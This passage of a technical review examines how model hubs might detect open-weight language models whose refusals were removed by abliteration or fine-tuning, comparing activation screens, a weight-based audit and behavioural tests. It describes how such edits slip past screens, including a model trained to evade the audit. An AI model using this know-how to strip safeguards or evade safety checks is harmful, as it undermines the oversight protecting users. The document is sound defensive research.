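AMS also missed a Gemma model, even though its maker had used abliteration. The model complied with all 20 requests, but its σ of 4.54 was barely below the original's 4.66. Searching other layers didn't help. Both models had their lowest σ at layer 8, 3.12 for the abliterated copy and 3.21 for the original. Both fell below 3.5 at two of the 30 layers searched, so any rule strict enough to flag the copy would have flagged the original too.

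Messenger reports that comparing the two models' directions does catch the copy, but the published figures don't clearly support this. At layer 33, which the paper calls Gemma's natural optimal layer, the cosine was 0.83 and σ fell 15 per cent, from 4.70 to 4.01. Both results are within AMS's limits.

The reported detection instead relies on other layers. Messenger writes that the cosine was below 0.8 at most of the layers tested. This is possible with an average of 0.84 only if the remaining layers were well above the average, and the paper doesn't list the individual values. The rule set out in the paper uses a single selected layer. Failing a model when many layers fall below 0.8 is a different, stricter rule, which might also reject more harmless fine-tunes.

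It is uncertain which layer AMS would select. The appendix gives layer 22 as the best one for Gemma and layer 16 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the discussion of directions uses layers 33 and 13. The choice of layer doesn't change the result for the abliterated Llama, because its σ falls by 41 per cent in the main comparison and 57 per cent at layer 13, and its cosine of 0.55 is far below the limit. For the abliterated Gemma, a difference of a few hundredths in the cosine could decide whether it passes.

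### Messenger's four classes

Messenger uses these results to divide modifications into four classes according to what they do to activations.

| Class | Examples | σ | Cosine with original | Which AMS test catches it, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training removal | Base Llama models, Dolphin | Below 1.5 | 0.38 for Dolphin 2.9 | Both |
| Abliteration that lowers σ and rotates the direction | Abliterated Llama | 3.33 | 0.45 on average, 0.30 at lowest | Both |
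| Abliteration that only rotates the direction | Abliterated Gemma | 4.54 | 0.84 on average, 0.70 at lowest | Comparison only |
| Behavioural fine-tuning | DarkIdol | 5.45 | "Preserved", no figure | Neither |

For the models in the study, the table separates two effects of modification: a smaller distance between harmful and harmless prompts, and a change in the direction between them. It also shows that two models labeled "abliterated" can produce very different screening results.

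The four-class scheme is much less reliable as a guide to new models, because three of the classes have a single example each and Messenger defined the classes after seeing the results. The training-removal class doesn't hold for every base model, since the base version of Gemma-2-9b passed with a lowest score of 5.29. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, scoring 2.75 on harmful content.

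The classes also don't match methods one to one, so knowing that a model was trained with SFT or DPO isn't enough to place it in the table. Fine-tuning appears in the first and last classes, and other results suggest it can produce the pattern in the third. For example, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's Mistral had a cosine of 0.74 with its original after training on three ordinary tasks, a larger rotation than the abliterated Gemma's average.

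### The two-signal audit on 94 checkpoints

Hurtado's larger sample includes checkpoints from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and from Qwen models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model. Of the 71 checkpoints that Hurtado fully processed, 14 still refused, which left 57 uncensored checkpoints to compare with the 37 benign ones.

Hurtado labeled models as uncensored or not by giving them harmful requests and classifying their responses with Qwen3Guard, a separate safety model. A second safety model from another developer gave the same label for 55 of 59 checkpoints. Three of the other four didn't refuse, but the second safety model classified none of their responses as harmful. The labels therefore seem fairly reliable.

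The main result is an AUROC of 0.95, which means that a randomly chosen uncensored checkpoint scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The refusal gap alone had an AUROC of 0.84, and weight energy had 0.90.

AUROC doesn't depend on a cutoff, but a hub has to pick one. To test whether a cutoff would transfer, Hurtado set it using all but one of the model families, applied it to the family left out, and repeated this for each family. The paper tests AMS the same way, so the results can be compared directly.

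| Screen | Recall on left-out families (95% interval) | False positive rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal gap and weight energy combined | 0.90 (0.81 to 0.96) | 0.11 (0.03 to 0.22) |
| Refusal gap (ρ) alone | 0.83 (0.72 to 0.91) | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.43) |
| Weight energy (E1) alone | 0.72 (0.60 to 0.82) | 0.11 (0.03 to 0.22) |
| AMS, comparison with reference | 0.42 (0.30 to 0.56) | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.34) |
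| AMS, separation score only | 0.35 | 0.06 (0.00 to 0.14) |

The abstract gives the false positive rate on left-out families, but its report that the audit missed only four of 57 comes from an easier test, in which Hurtado chose the cutoff using all the checkpoints. The recall of 0.90 on left-out families implies five or six misses. The difference is small, but the recall on left-out families better indicates how the audit would do on an unfamiliar family.

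AMS missed more than half of the 57 uncensored checkpoints, most of which are presumably abliterations. Its separation score caught about 20 and its comparison about 24. DarkIdol therefore looks less exceptional than it does in Messenger's sample, and fine-tuning can't be the main reason AMS misses models. Hurtado has an interest in the new audit doing well, and nobody seems to have repeated the evaluation independently.

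The 0.42 may also understate how well AMS works. Hurtado says the comparison measured σ relative to a reference and doesn't mention the cosine between directions. If the test left out the cosine, it omitted the part of AMS that Messenger credits with catching the abliterated Gemma.

The audit's five false positives in the easier test were three of the 26 benign fine-tunes (12 per cent) and two of the nine merges (22 per cent). Two wrongly flagged merges are too few to establish that the rates differ.

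### How many of the 57 were fine-tunes

The 57 uncensored checkpoints may include fine-tunes as well as abliterations, but the paper doesn't report how many of each. Hurtado offers, on request, a file listing the recorded method for every checkpoint.

Without it, nobody can calculate the audit's recall on fine-tunes. Hurtado gives one indirect clue by describing the four missed checkpoints in the easier test as ordinary abliteration variants. Taken literally, this means the audit caught every uncensored fine-tune in the set.

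How much that would show depends on the number of fine-tunes in the set, which is missing. If there were ten and the audit caught them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 31 per cent. The limit would be 71 per cent with three fine-tunes and 97.5 per cent with one. The set could also have contained none, since the definition allows uncensored fine-tunes but does not guarantee that any passed the selection.

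### Six Qwen models trained with SFT and DPO

In one test aimed directly at fine-tuning, Hurtado trained all the weights of six Qwen models with SFT or DPO and found that weight energy "stays high even as the model becomes uncensored". Hurtado takes this to mean that ordinary fine-tuning won't get past the audit, and that a model has to be trained specifically to evade it.

This may be consistent with the DarkIdol result, because AMS measures activations, while weight energy measures the change in the weights. A concentrated change can leave the gap between harmful and harmless prompts almost intact, as it did when Hurtado erased a direction at right angles to the refusal direction. DarkIdol could be such a model, with a normal σ and a high weight energy. Nobody has published its weight energy or refusal gap, so it might equally pass the audit too.

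The claim about the six models takes up one sentence, and most of what a reader would need to assess it is missing. The paper doesn't give:

- how many of the six used SFT and how many used DPO
- the size of each model, its training data or the length of training
- the weight energy, refusal gap or combined score of any of them
- how often each complied with harmful requests before and after training

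The paper doesn't define "high", which might mean above the flagging line of 0.5. Even a weight energy of 1.0 wouldn't guarantee a flag from the combined audit, because a refusal gap near 1 lowers the total. If the gap hardly changed in these six models, as some SFT research would suggest, their scores might have been close to the cutoff.

The result is also a little surprising, because training all of a model's weights on varied examples tends to spread the change over many pieces, and only about eight of the 37 benign checkpoints had a weight energy of 0.5 or more. The changes in the six runs may have been unusually concentrated for some reason, such as a small dataset with very similar responses. If so, a longer run on more varied data could score lower even if nobody was trying to evade the screen.

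Hurtado also trained one Qwen model, with 1.5 billion weights, to evade the audit. It had a weight energy of 0.29 and a refusal gap of 1.82, both of which look benign, but it gave unsafe responses to all 20 held-out harmful prompts. It scored 0.58 on a general knowledge test, compared with 0.59 for the original. This is a single small model, and its maker knew exactly how the screen worked. Still, its refusal gap was larger than the original's even though it hardly refused at all, which makes it hard to treat the gap as a direct measure of refusal.

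The audit also depends on having the right reference. Choosing the wrong one by mistake may not matter much. When Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen chat model with the base model instead of the original chat model, the weight energy fell only from 1.0 to 0.77, and the audit still detected the abliteration. When the reference was itself an abliterated relative of the candidate, the audit missed both checkpoints tested, with refusal gaps of 0.69 and 0.73. It is harder to be sure of the reference when a model's history is poorly documented, as DarkIdol's is.

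### What the small samples allow

AMS missed one of the three uncensored fine-tunes in its main test. An exact 95 per cent interval shows which true miss rates are compatible with that. At the upper end, p is the rate at which three models would produce one miss or none only 2.5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = 0.025

The true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent. The lower limit is the miss rate at which at least one miss would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time.

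If all six Qwen models had a weight energy above the flagging line, the screen missed none of them. If p is the chance that the screen misses a given model, the chance of no misses in six is (1 − p)⁶, which falls to 0.025 when p is about 0.46.

| Test | Missed | Exact 95% interval for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| AMS, uncensored fine-tunes in the main test | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% |
| AMS, with the two models from the appendix | 1 of 5 | 1% to 72% |
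| AMS separation score, abliterated models | 1 of 2 | 1% to 99% |
| Two-signal audit, all uncensored checkpoints, easier test | 4 of 57 | 2% to 17% |
| Weight energy, Qwen models trained with SFT or DPO | 0 of 6 | 0% to 46% |

Only the interval for the 57 checkpoints is narrow enough to be of much use, and an unknown share of those checkpoints were fine-tuned. The intervals for fine-tuned models overlap almost completely, so they are not evidence that weight energy detects fine-tuning better than AMS does.

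These calculations also assume that the models are an independent, random sample of those people upload. The two Dolphins are from the same series, and the six Qwen models are from one family and one researcher, so the real uncertainty is greater. Even with a random sample, a screen would have to catch 36 uncensored fine-tunes in a row before the upper end of the interval fell below 10 per cent.

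## Why a fine-tuned model can pass

A model could stop refusing and still pass an activation screen for at least three reasons. Training may have removed refusal along directions that the screen doesn't measure. It may have left the internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests intact but broken its link to refusal. Or it may have changed activations at a layer or token that the screen doesn't read.

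The table lists each explanation's predictions. A harmfulness probe is any classifier or score that uses a model's activations to estimate whether a request is harmful, like the score Zhao and colleagues used.

| Explanation | Refusal gap (ρ) | Direction similarity | Weight energy (E1) | Harmfulness probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal removed along other directions | Near 1 if removing them doesn't disturb the measured direction, otherwise lower | High under the same condition | High if an edit erased one direction, unpredictable after training | Still works |
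| Harmful and harmless requests still distinct, but link to refusal broken | Near 1, perhaps somewhat lower | High | Unpredictable | Still works |
| Screen reads the wrong layer or token | Near 1 where the screen reads, lower elsewhere | High where the screen reads, perhaps low elsewhere | Unpredictable, and undefined (0/0) if training left the measured matrices unchanged | Still works at the end of the request |

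The explanations make such similar predictions that a screen's scores can't show which is right. The harmfulness probe doesn't help much either. Hurtado suggests that such a probe could flag a checkpoint that gets past the refusal gap, but the scores Zhao and colleagues measured barely changed when refusal disappeared.

More than one explanation can be true at once. A model that has stopped refusing must differ from the original somewhere, if only in its last layer, because it produces different words. If training broke the link to refusal late in the network, a screen that reads the middle layers is also reading the wrong layers.

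### Refusal cones and independent directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimisation to look for refusal directions, instead of averaging activations. They wanted directions that made a model answer harmful requests when erased and refuse harmless ones when added, with little effect on its other responses. They then looked for whole regions of such directions, called refusal cones. A cone contains every direction of the form

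λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b's are unit vectors at right angles to each other and the λ's are zero or positive, with at least one above zero. In two dimensions, a cone is the quarter of the plane between two perpendicular arrows. Negative λ's are excluded because they could weaken refusal instead of strengthening it.

To test each cone, the researchers sampled 256 directions from it and erased them one at a time. They found cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. As they added dimensions, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

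If a cone of directions produces refusal, a model can stop refusing without a low ρ, but it may not. If nothing else changes, erasing any direction more than 45 degrees from the measured one leaves ρ above Hurtado's cutoff of 0.5. Half of a two-dimensional cone is more than 45 degrees from the measured direction if that direction lies along an edge, but none of it is if the direction runs through the middle.

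Erasing a direction at right angles to the measured one should leave ρ at 1, at least in the layer where the edit happens. Later layers are more complicated, because they transform the activations in non-linear ways. In Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction at right angles to the usual one, but erasing either still reduced the other's presence in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter test, called representational independence. Two directions v and w pass if, at every layer,

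cos(x, v) = cos(x without w, v)

and the same holds with v and w swapped. Here x is the model's normal activation and "x without w" is its activation when w is erased throughout the network.

Several directions met this standard and still affected refusal, although those found later had less effect. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing more of them at once removed more refusals, and erasing four or more had a greater effect than erasing the usual direction. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend on several partly separate directions, so a screen that measures only one could miss damage to the others.

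Some public models may fit this explanation. At the 0.5 cutoff, ρ alone flagged 63 per cent of Hurtado's 57 uncensored checkpoints and missed about 21. One of the two reasons Hurtado gives for such misses is that some abliteration tools remove refusal along several directions at once.

Hurtado's check with a direction at right angles to the measured one gives this explanation weaker support. Erasing that direction left ρ at about 0.99, but the model still refused. The check therefore shows that ρ can fail to detect an edit, but not that this can happen when the edit removes refusal.

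One failed attempt doesn't rule the explanation out. A model's activations have thousands of dimensions, and most directions perpendicular to the measured one probably have nothing to do with refusal. Hurtado's paper doesn't specify how the erased direction was chosen. The ρ of 0.99 is a hint that the direction played no part in refusal, since the perpendicular refusal directions in Gemma 2 2B did disturb each other. A fairer test would use several directions that other experiments had already linked to refusal.

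The most relevant evidence for DarkIdol comes from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat model it is supposedly based on. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, erased a single direction in that model and reduced its refusal rate on harmful requests from 68 to 20 per cent. That direction therefore accounted for roughly 70 per cent of the refusals, which leaves a limited role for others, although the experiment didn't test erasing the others while keeping this one.

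### Detecting a topic without acting on it

A model may recognise a harmful request and answer it anyway. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) draws a general distinction between detection, in which a model's activations encode the kind of request it has received, and routing, the learned process that turns that information into a refusal, an evasion or an answer. Frank's experiments on nine open-weight models from five developers concerned political censorship, not harmful requests, so the results apply here only by analogy.

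Frank used 24 questions about topics that are sensitive in China, such as Tiananmen Square, and 24 matched questions on other topics. A linear classifier trained on the activations at the last token separated the two groups perfectly in every model and at every layer tested. But in Qwen3-8B, the same kind of classifier also perfectly separated questions about food from questions about technology, and it reached 100 per cent accuracy at most layers after Frank shuffled the labels at random. With 48 prompts and 4,096 numbers in each activation, a classifier can find a direction that separates almost any two groups.

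Testing the classifier on prompts it hasn't seen is more informative. When it was trained on shuffled labels, its accuracy on new prompts was about 50 per cent, the same as guessing. With the real labels, Frank trained it on all but one sensitive topic and tested it on the one left out. At the best layer of each of the eight models reported, average accuracy was between 94 and 100 per cent, so these models seem to represent political sensitivity in general.

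The models varied widely in how they used that information. On the same sensitive questions in Chinese, Qwen2.5-7B gave answers that human reviewers labelled as propaganda 94 per cent of the time, while 88 per cent of GLM-4-9B's answers were accurate. GLM-Z1-9B answered all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused three of 16 in Chinese.

Frank's clearest example of detection without routing is Yi-1.5-9B. It refused none of the political questions in English, even though classifiers could identify those questions from its activations. This is weak evidence because Frank excluded Yi from the main results over problems with its data.

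AMS's separation score, σ, has some of the same weaknesses as these classifiers. AMS calculates a direction and tests it on the same 16 pairs of prompts, so a high σ may show only that a model can distinguish those prompts. A high score isn't automatic, since the base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored only 0.69, but Frank would still count this test as the weakest of four levels of evidence. The stronger levels, in ascending order, are success on a category left out of training, a change in behaviour when the direction is removed, and an analysis of how the model then goes wrong.

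The wording of the prompts could account for part of the score. Maskey and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish correct refusals of harmful requests from mistaken refusals of harmless ones. It was highly accurate from the first layer, and they suspected it was picking up surface differences between the texts, which came from different datasets. AMS reduces this problem by pairing prompts with similar wording, but the paired prompts still differ in words such as "explosive device" and "birdhouse". DarkIdol's σ was already at least 4.01 a fifth of the way through the network, which is early for a decision about whether to refuse.

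A follow-up, *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), looks for the components that do the routing and also covers refusals of harmful requests. It focuses on attention heads, which move information between tokens. In each of Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, Frank identified one middle-layer head that seems to start the process and later heads that strengthen the push towards refusal. Disabling the middle-layer head reduced the contributions of five of the six later heads tested in Qwen, three of five in Phi and two of three in Gemma.

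One of the affected heads in Phi is in layer 29, too late in the network for a change there to affect ρ.

### Layers and tokens the screen doesn't read

An activation screen's result depends on where in the model it measures. Messenger found no drop in DarkIdol's σ across most of the network, but the search stopped at 90 per cent of the depth. It also couldn't cover the output matrix, which converts the final activation into a score for each possible next token. Messenger lists changes confined to the output layer as outside AMS's scope.

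Choosing which token to examine is especially difficult with reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before giving a final response. An ordinary chat model has to decide whether to refuse by the time it starts its response, so the last token of the prompt is a sensible place to look. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, point out that a reasoning model could decide there, during the written reasoning, or when it moves on to its response.

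Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to estimate from activations how strongly a model was heading towards a refusal, and applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In models that did badly on safety tests, the probe's score stayed about as high as in safer related models for much of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the end. Models that did well on safety tests, including Phi and the reasoning version of Qwen3, showed little or no drop.

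A screen that reads only the last token of the prompt could therefore get a normal result from a reasoning model that goes on to comply. Hurtado gives this as the other reason for ρ's misses. E1 doesn't depend on any token, and Hurtado reports that it still flagged edited models of this kind. Some apparent misses may also be labelling errors, because Hurtado's labels came from responses with the reasoning removed. Hurtado calls checking the written reasoning an open problem.

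### Which explanation fits DarkIdol

The best explanation for DarkIdol, although the evidence is thin, is that it still recognises harm but no longer refuses in response. Its σ on harmful content is almost the same as that of Meta's original, so it evidently still distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned other models, which lost their refusals while their harmfulness scores stayed intact.

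Fine-tuning could remove refusal along other directions, but it would probably have to involve several of them. When Wollschläger and colleagues erased the first independent direction they found, the model complied with roughly 36 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 97 per cent for DarkIdol. This comparison is rough because the models and requests differed.

Hidden reasoning is an unlikely cause, because DarkIdol's supposed parent is an ordinary chat model that doesn't reason in writing before it answers. But AMS could be reading an unhelpful token. Messenger mentions the chat template only for generating responses. If AMS scans requests without the template, Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that σ mainly reflects harmfulness. A change in the late layers is also plausible and would be one way to break the link.

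This judgement rests almost entirely on σ, because nobody has published DarkIdol's ρ, E1 or cosine with the original.

Anyone who calculates the cosine should use more than AMS's 16 prompt pairs. Frank estimated a cosine of 0.83 between Yi's political and safety directions with eight pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, but only 0.06 with 120 pairs. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for comparing directions, although AMS's comparison is less fragile because it uses the same prompts on both models.

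### Restoring the original model's computation

Researchers could decide between the explanations with cross-model activation patching, which *Weight Patching* (2026) describes. This technique runs two related models on the same input and copies activations from one into the other. Researchers would give both models a harmful request that Meta's original refuses, copy the original's activations into DarkIdol one part at a time, and observe which parts make DarkIdol refuse again.

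They could measure the effect by adapting a formula that Nguyen and colleagues use for patching within a single model:

restoration = (m_patched − m_DarkIdol) / (m_original − m_DarkIdol)

Here m is the model's score for its most likely refusing token minus its score for its most likely complying token. If m is 6 in the original model, −1 in DarkIdol and 2.5 after a patch, the patch restores 3.5 of the 7 lost points, or half.

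The researchers could first copy the original model's whole residual stream into DarkIdol at one layer, for every token of the prompt, and let DarkIdol's remaining layers run. If refusal returns after a patch at layer 15, DarkIdol's later layers can still produce a refusal, so training must have changed the activations that reach them. The researchers could then restore only the part of the activations that lies along the original refusal direction and, in a separate test, only the rest. If refusal returns only in the second test, DarkIdol lost its refusals through changes along other directions.

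If a complete patch at layer 21 has no effect, refusal breaks down after that layer, because DarkIdol's remaining layers don't produce a refusal even when they receive the original's activations. Restoring the original's later layers one by one would then show where this happens. Patching one token at a time would show whether the screen measures the wrong position. A patch at the last layer would prove nothing, because it copies the original's output into DarkIdol.

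It would also help to run the experiment in reverse, by copying DarkIdol's middle-layer activations into Meta's original. If the original still refused, those activations would contain everything it needs in order to refuse. That would be strong evidence that DarkIdol's link to refusal breaks after the layers that ρ covers.

*Question, Then Affirm* (2026) reports a similar experiment within one model. In 13 selected cases, restoring part of the activation difference between two versions of a request made the model refuse again. Removing the component along the refusal direction largely eliminated this effect. The cases involved changes to the prompt, not the weights, but they show that the technique can separate the refusal direction from everything else.

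Restoring one small part at a time may not be enough to bring back refusal. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on two versions of a prompt, only one of which told it to withhold an answer. Copying activations between the two at a single position could release the answer, but restoring the refusal required patches at many positions.

Frank found a similar pattern when weakening refusal in Phi-4-mini. The model still refused in 32 of 33 responses after an intervention on the early routing head alone, but in only eight after an intervention on ten heads across several layers. So if one patch does not restore refusal, researchers should try patching larger groups of layers and tokens before drawing a conclusion.

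A successful patch can also be misleading. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied attacks that write the start of a model's response for it. These attacks cut refusal to 7 per cent in a small Qwen model and to zero in Phi-3. Replacing the full residual stream with activations from refused requests raised refusal to 100 per cent in both models, but so did using activations from harmless requests. The researchers concluded that the patch was disrupting the models generally. The DarkIdol experiment would need the same control, and restored refusals would count as evidence only if the original model's activations for harmless requests didn't also produce them.

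Researchers could also copy the original model's weights into DarkIdol a few layers at a time, which would show more directly which weight changes stop it from refusing. Both sets of weights are public, and researchers could run either experiment without knowing whether DarkIdol's maker used SFT, DPO or a merge.

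## What missed models mean for monitoring

A screen's overall recall is an average of its recall on each removal method, weighted by how common each method is among the uncensored models it checks. If w is a method's share of those models and R is the screen's recall on that method, then

overall recall = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 70 per cent of uncensored models are abliterated and 30 per cent are fine-tuned, and that a screen has a recall of 0.90 on the abliterated models but 0.33 on the fine-tuned ones. Its overall recall is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.33, or 0.73. If the shares were reversed, its overall recall would be 0.50.

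The 0.90 matches the recall Hurtado's audit achieved on left-out model families, although some models in that test may have been fine-tunes. The 0.33 only illustrates poor performance, because nobody has tested a screen on enough fine-tunes to give a reliable figure.

The average also does not show that most of the missed models would be fine-tunes. Out of 100 uncensored models, this screen would miss about 27, of which 7 would be abliterated and 20 fine-tuned. Fine-tunes would make up 30 per cent of the uncensored models but 74 per cent of those missed.

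### What a pass is worth

The chance that a passed model is uncensored also depends on how many candidates are uncensored to begin with. If p is that share, R is recall and F is the false positive rate, then

P(uncensored | pass) = p(1 − R) / [p(1 − R) + (1 − p)(1 − F)]

Suppose a hub screens 1,000 models, of which 100 are uncensored, and the false positive rate is 0.11. The screen wrongly flags 99 of the 900 benign models and passes the other 801.

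| Recall | Uncensored models that pass | Chance that a passed model is uncensored | Chance that a flagged model is uncensored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 1.2% | 48% |
| 0.73 | 27 | 3.3% | 42% |
| 0.33 | 67 | 7.7% | 25% |

Before the test, each model had a 10 per cent chance of being uncensored. At a recall of 0.90, a pass lowers that chance to 1.2 per cent, which is very useful. At 0.33, it lowers the chance only to 7.7 per cent, so the hub has learned little. At 0.11, a pass would give the hub no information, because the screen would flag uncensored and benign models equally often.

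The middle row applies only when the hub doesn't know how the model was modified. If the hub knows from the model card that the model is a fine-tune, it should use the recall for fine-tunes, even if the overall recall is higher.

When uncensored models are rarer, a model that passes the screen is less likely to be uncensored, but a larger share of flags are wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 models were uncensored, a screen with a recall of 0.90 would correctly flag nine and wrongly flag 109. Hurtado argues that a flag should lead to a manual review instead of a rejection, so a false positive would waste a reviewer's time. A hub could still be unwilling to do twelve wasted reviews for every useful one.

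### How people uncensor the models they publish

The most detailed recent count of these models is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers January 2024 to early March 2026. It found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face, along with 8,164 compressed copies of such models and 547 merges.

Much of the recent growth came from Heretic, a tool released in late 2025 that performs abliteration with a single command. Producers published about 89 original models per month before its release and about 338 per month afterwards. Heretic accounted for 54 per cent of new original models in early 2026.

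The survey doesn't give the share made by fine-tuning. The researchers found no sign of the method in the public descriptions of 21 per cent of the originals. They could tell that another 17 per cent were abliterated, but not which tool was used.

These figures allow a rough upper limit on the share of models that were fine-tuned. At about 338 models a month, roughly 1,520 appeared in the four and a half months after Heretic's release. If Heretic's share was about 54 per cent throughout, it produced some 820 of them, or 24 per cent of all 3,471 originals. Adding the 17 per cent with no named tool brings the abliterated share to at least 41 per cent, so at most 59 per cent were fine-tuned. The true fine-tuned share is probably well below that, because the remainder also includes models abliterated with older tools.

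With the recalls assumed above, overall recall falls from 0.90 to 0.56 as the fine-tuned share rises from zero to 59 per cent. Heretic alone accounts for at least 54 per cent of the models published in early 2026, so overall recall for that period would be at least 0.64. A screen could therefore seem to improve between 2024 and 2026 just because more people had switched to the method it detects best.

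That improvement might not last, because abliteration is changing too. Young notes that Heretic's default method is now Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, which doesn't use a refusal direction. Recall measured on older, direction-based edits may not apply to newer Heretic models.

Some models also fall into both categories. For example, Dolphin's maker used fine-tuning and an abliteration-style edit to produce a version commissioned by Venice.ai, a company that sells access to uncensored models.

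The survey has two more general weaknesses. 10a Labs sorted the repositories with a single pass of GPT-5 and didn't check its accuracy against human labels. It also found most of the models by searching for terms associated with uncensoring, so the survey mainly covers models whose makers advertise what they did. A hub can find those models by name, so it needs a screen mainly for models that look like ordinary fine-tunes or claim to be the original, and the mix of methods among those could be quite different.

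### Uploads and use

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. The Dolphin family accounted for 499 of them, or 30 per cent. 10a Labs attributes this share mainly to Dolphin's default availability in Ollama, a model registry that lets developers add a model with one command.

Upload-weighted recall counts every published model equally, so a rarely downloaded Heretic model counts as much as a popular Dolphin model. Use-weighted recall gives more weight to models that more people use. The two will differ whenever a screen detects popular models at a higher or lower rate than other models.

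AMS may have higher recall when models are weighted by use than when every upload counts equally. Its separation score caught only 35 per cent of the uncensored models in Hurtado's test, but it flagged both Dolphin models that Messenger tested. Suppose it catches every Dolphin and 35 per cent of everything else. If Dolphins were 2 per cent of uploads, an invented figure, its upload-weighted recall would be 0.36. If their share of use matched their 30 per cent share of applications, its use-weighted recall would be 0.55.

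Two Dolphins are too few to give much confidence in this estimate. Even with both caught, the true recall on Dolphins could be as low as 16 per cent, which would reduce the use-weighted figure to 0.29. The applications also use other versions of Dolphin, including the Venice one, which might score differently. Nobody has published scores from Hurtado's audit for any Dolphin, so the same calculation isn't possible for the audit.

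The number of applications is a crude measure of use, because an application with no users counts as much as one with thousands. Models from the producer huihui-ai appeared in only 109 of the 1,643 applications, but those 109 had 4,264 of the total of about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). Weighting applications by stars would therefore give huihui-ai's models much more influence than counting each application equally.

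A hub should weight by uploads if it wants to know how many uncensored uploads it has failed to label, but anyone estimating how many people a missed model could affect should weight by use. To estimate misuse, it might be better still to count only the 411 applications that 10a Labs classified as explicitly malicious.

### Weight comparison needs a trusted original

Comparing a candidate's weights with the original model's could reveal a fine-tune whose activations look normal, since training has to change some weights. But this only works if the hub has the right original, and an uploader who chooses the original can name a model that is already uncensored.

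Hurtado therefore recommends that hubs reject references supplied by uploaders and obtain the original through a channel that ties the weights to their publisher, such as a publisher-signed hash (a short fingerprint of the file) or a hardware-backed record of how the model was trained. Hurtado also suggests running the audit on the claimed parent, which might reveal that it was already abliterated, but hasn't tested this.

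These measures need publishers to cooperate, and they work best for models with one well-known parent. A merge can have several parents, some of which may be obscure. Even a single parent may be the wrong model to compare with. Dolphin 2.9.4, for example, comes from Meta's base model. If the hub used that base model as the reference, the refusal gap would measure how much Dolphin differs from a model that was never trained to refuse. If it used Meta's chat model, the weight difference would include all the changes Meta made to turn the base model into a chat model.

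Compressed copies are another practical problem, because they outnumber the originals by more than two to one. Messenger notes that a hash can't match a compressed copy to its original, since the files differ even when the model behaves the same. AMS scores changed little under compression, but none of the 37 benign models in Hurtado's test was a compressed copy, so the audit's false positive rate on compressed copies is unknown. A hub could instead screen the uncompressed original once and apply the result to its copies, if it could verify which original each copy came from.

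A large or concentrated weight change doesn't show that a model has stopped refusing, because extra safety training can also produce one. A hub still has to test how the model behaves.

### Behavioural tests and how to score them

Messenger advises following every AMS pass with a behavioural test. The test adds little time per model, because sending 20 harmful requests took two to three minutes.

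In the example of 1,000 candidates, between 811 and 868 pass the screen, depending on its recall. Testing each of these with 20 requests would take roughly 27 to 43 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 33 to 50 hours for testing all 1,000. If every model that passes needs a follow-up test, the screen reduces the number of behavioural tests by only 13 to 19 per cent. The better reason to use both the screen and behavioural tests is that the screen might catch a model that someone has trained to refuse well-known test questions.

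Testing a model with 20 unsafe requests can help show whether it has been uncensored. Messenger cites a 2025 survey by Benjamin Sokhansanj in which modified models complied with 74 to 80 per cent of unsafe requests and originals with 19 per cent. If every uncensored model complied at a rate of 74 per cent, a rule that flagged models answering at least 10 of the 20 requests would miss about 0.5 per cent of them. If every original complied at a rate of 19 per cent, the rule would wrongly flag about 0.2 per cent.

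Real models vary much more than this. Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 57 per cent of Messenger's requests, so this rule would flag it. A hub should therefore, where it can, compare each model with its original on the same requests.

The results also depend on how the tester recognises a refusal. Phrase matching, which Messenger used, takes little compute, but it can miss refusals with unusual wording, and fine-tuning often changes a model's wording. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, used a language model to judge refusals because phrase matching undercounts them in fine-tuned models. They add that the size of the undercount depends on the model's style, which makes it hard to correct for.

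*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) shows how far phrase matching can undercount refusals. Two people labelled 200 responses from 32 models and identified 94 refusals. Matching against HarmBench's list of 31 phrases found only 53 of them and wrongly counted about four other responses as refusals. This gives a refusal rate of about 29 per cent, compared with 47 per cent from the human labels. Most of the missed refusals used indirect language. A judge model trained for the task found 93 per cent of the refusals.

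Other comparisons found smaller or different errors:

- In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, phrase matching agreed with human labels on 90.0 per cent of responses to XSTest, and the classifier WildGuard agreed on 96.3 per cent.
- Young expected phrase matching to undercount refusals in abliterated models, but on average it didn't when it examined the first 100 tokens. For individual models, however, it differed from WildGuard by an average of 7 percentage points.
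- Nguyen and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 usually reported fewer mistaken refusals than phrase matching did in fine-tuned Gemma models. In the base model, it reported more (3.2 per cent against 0.4).

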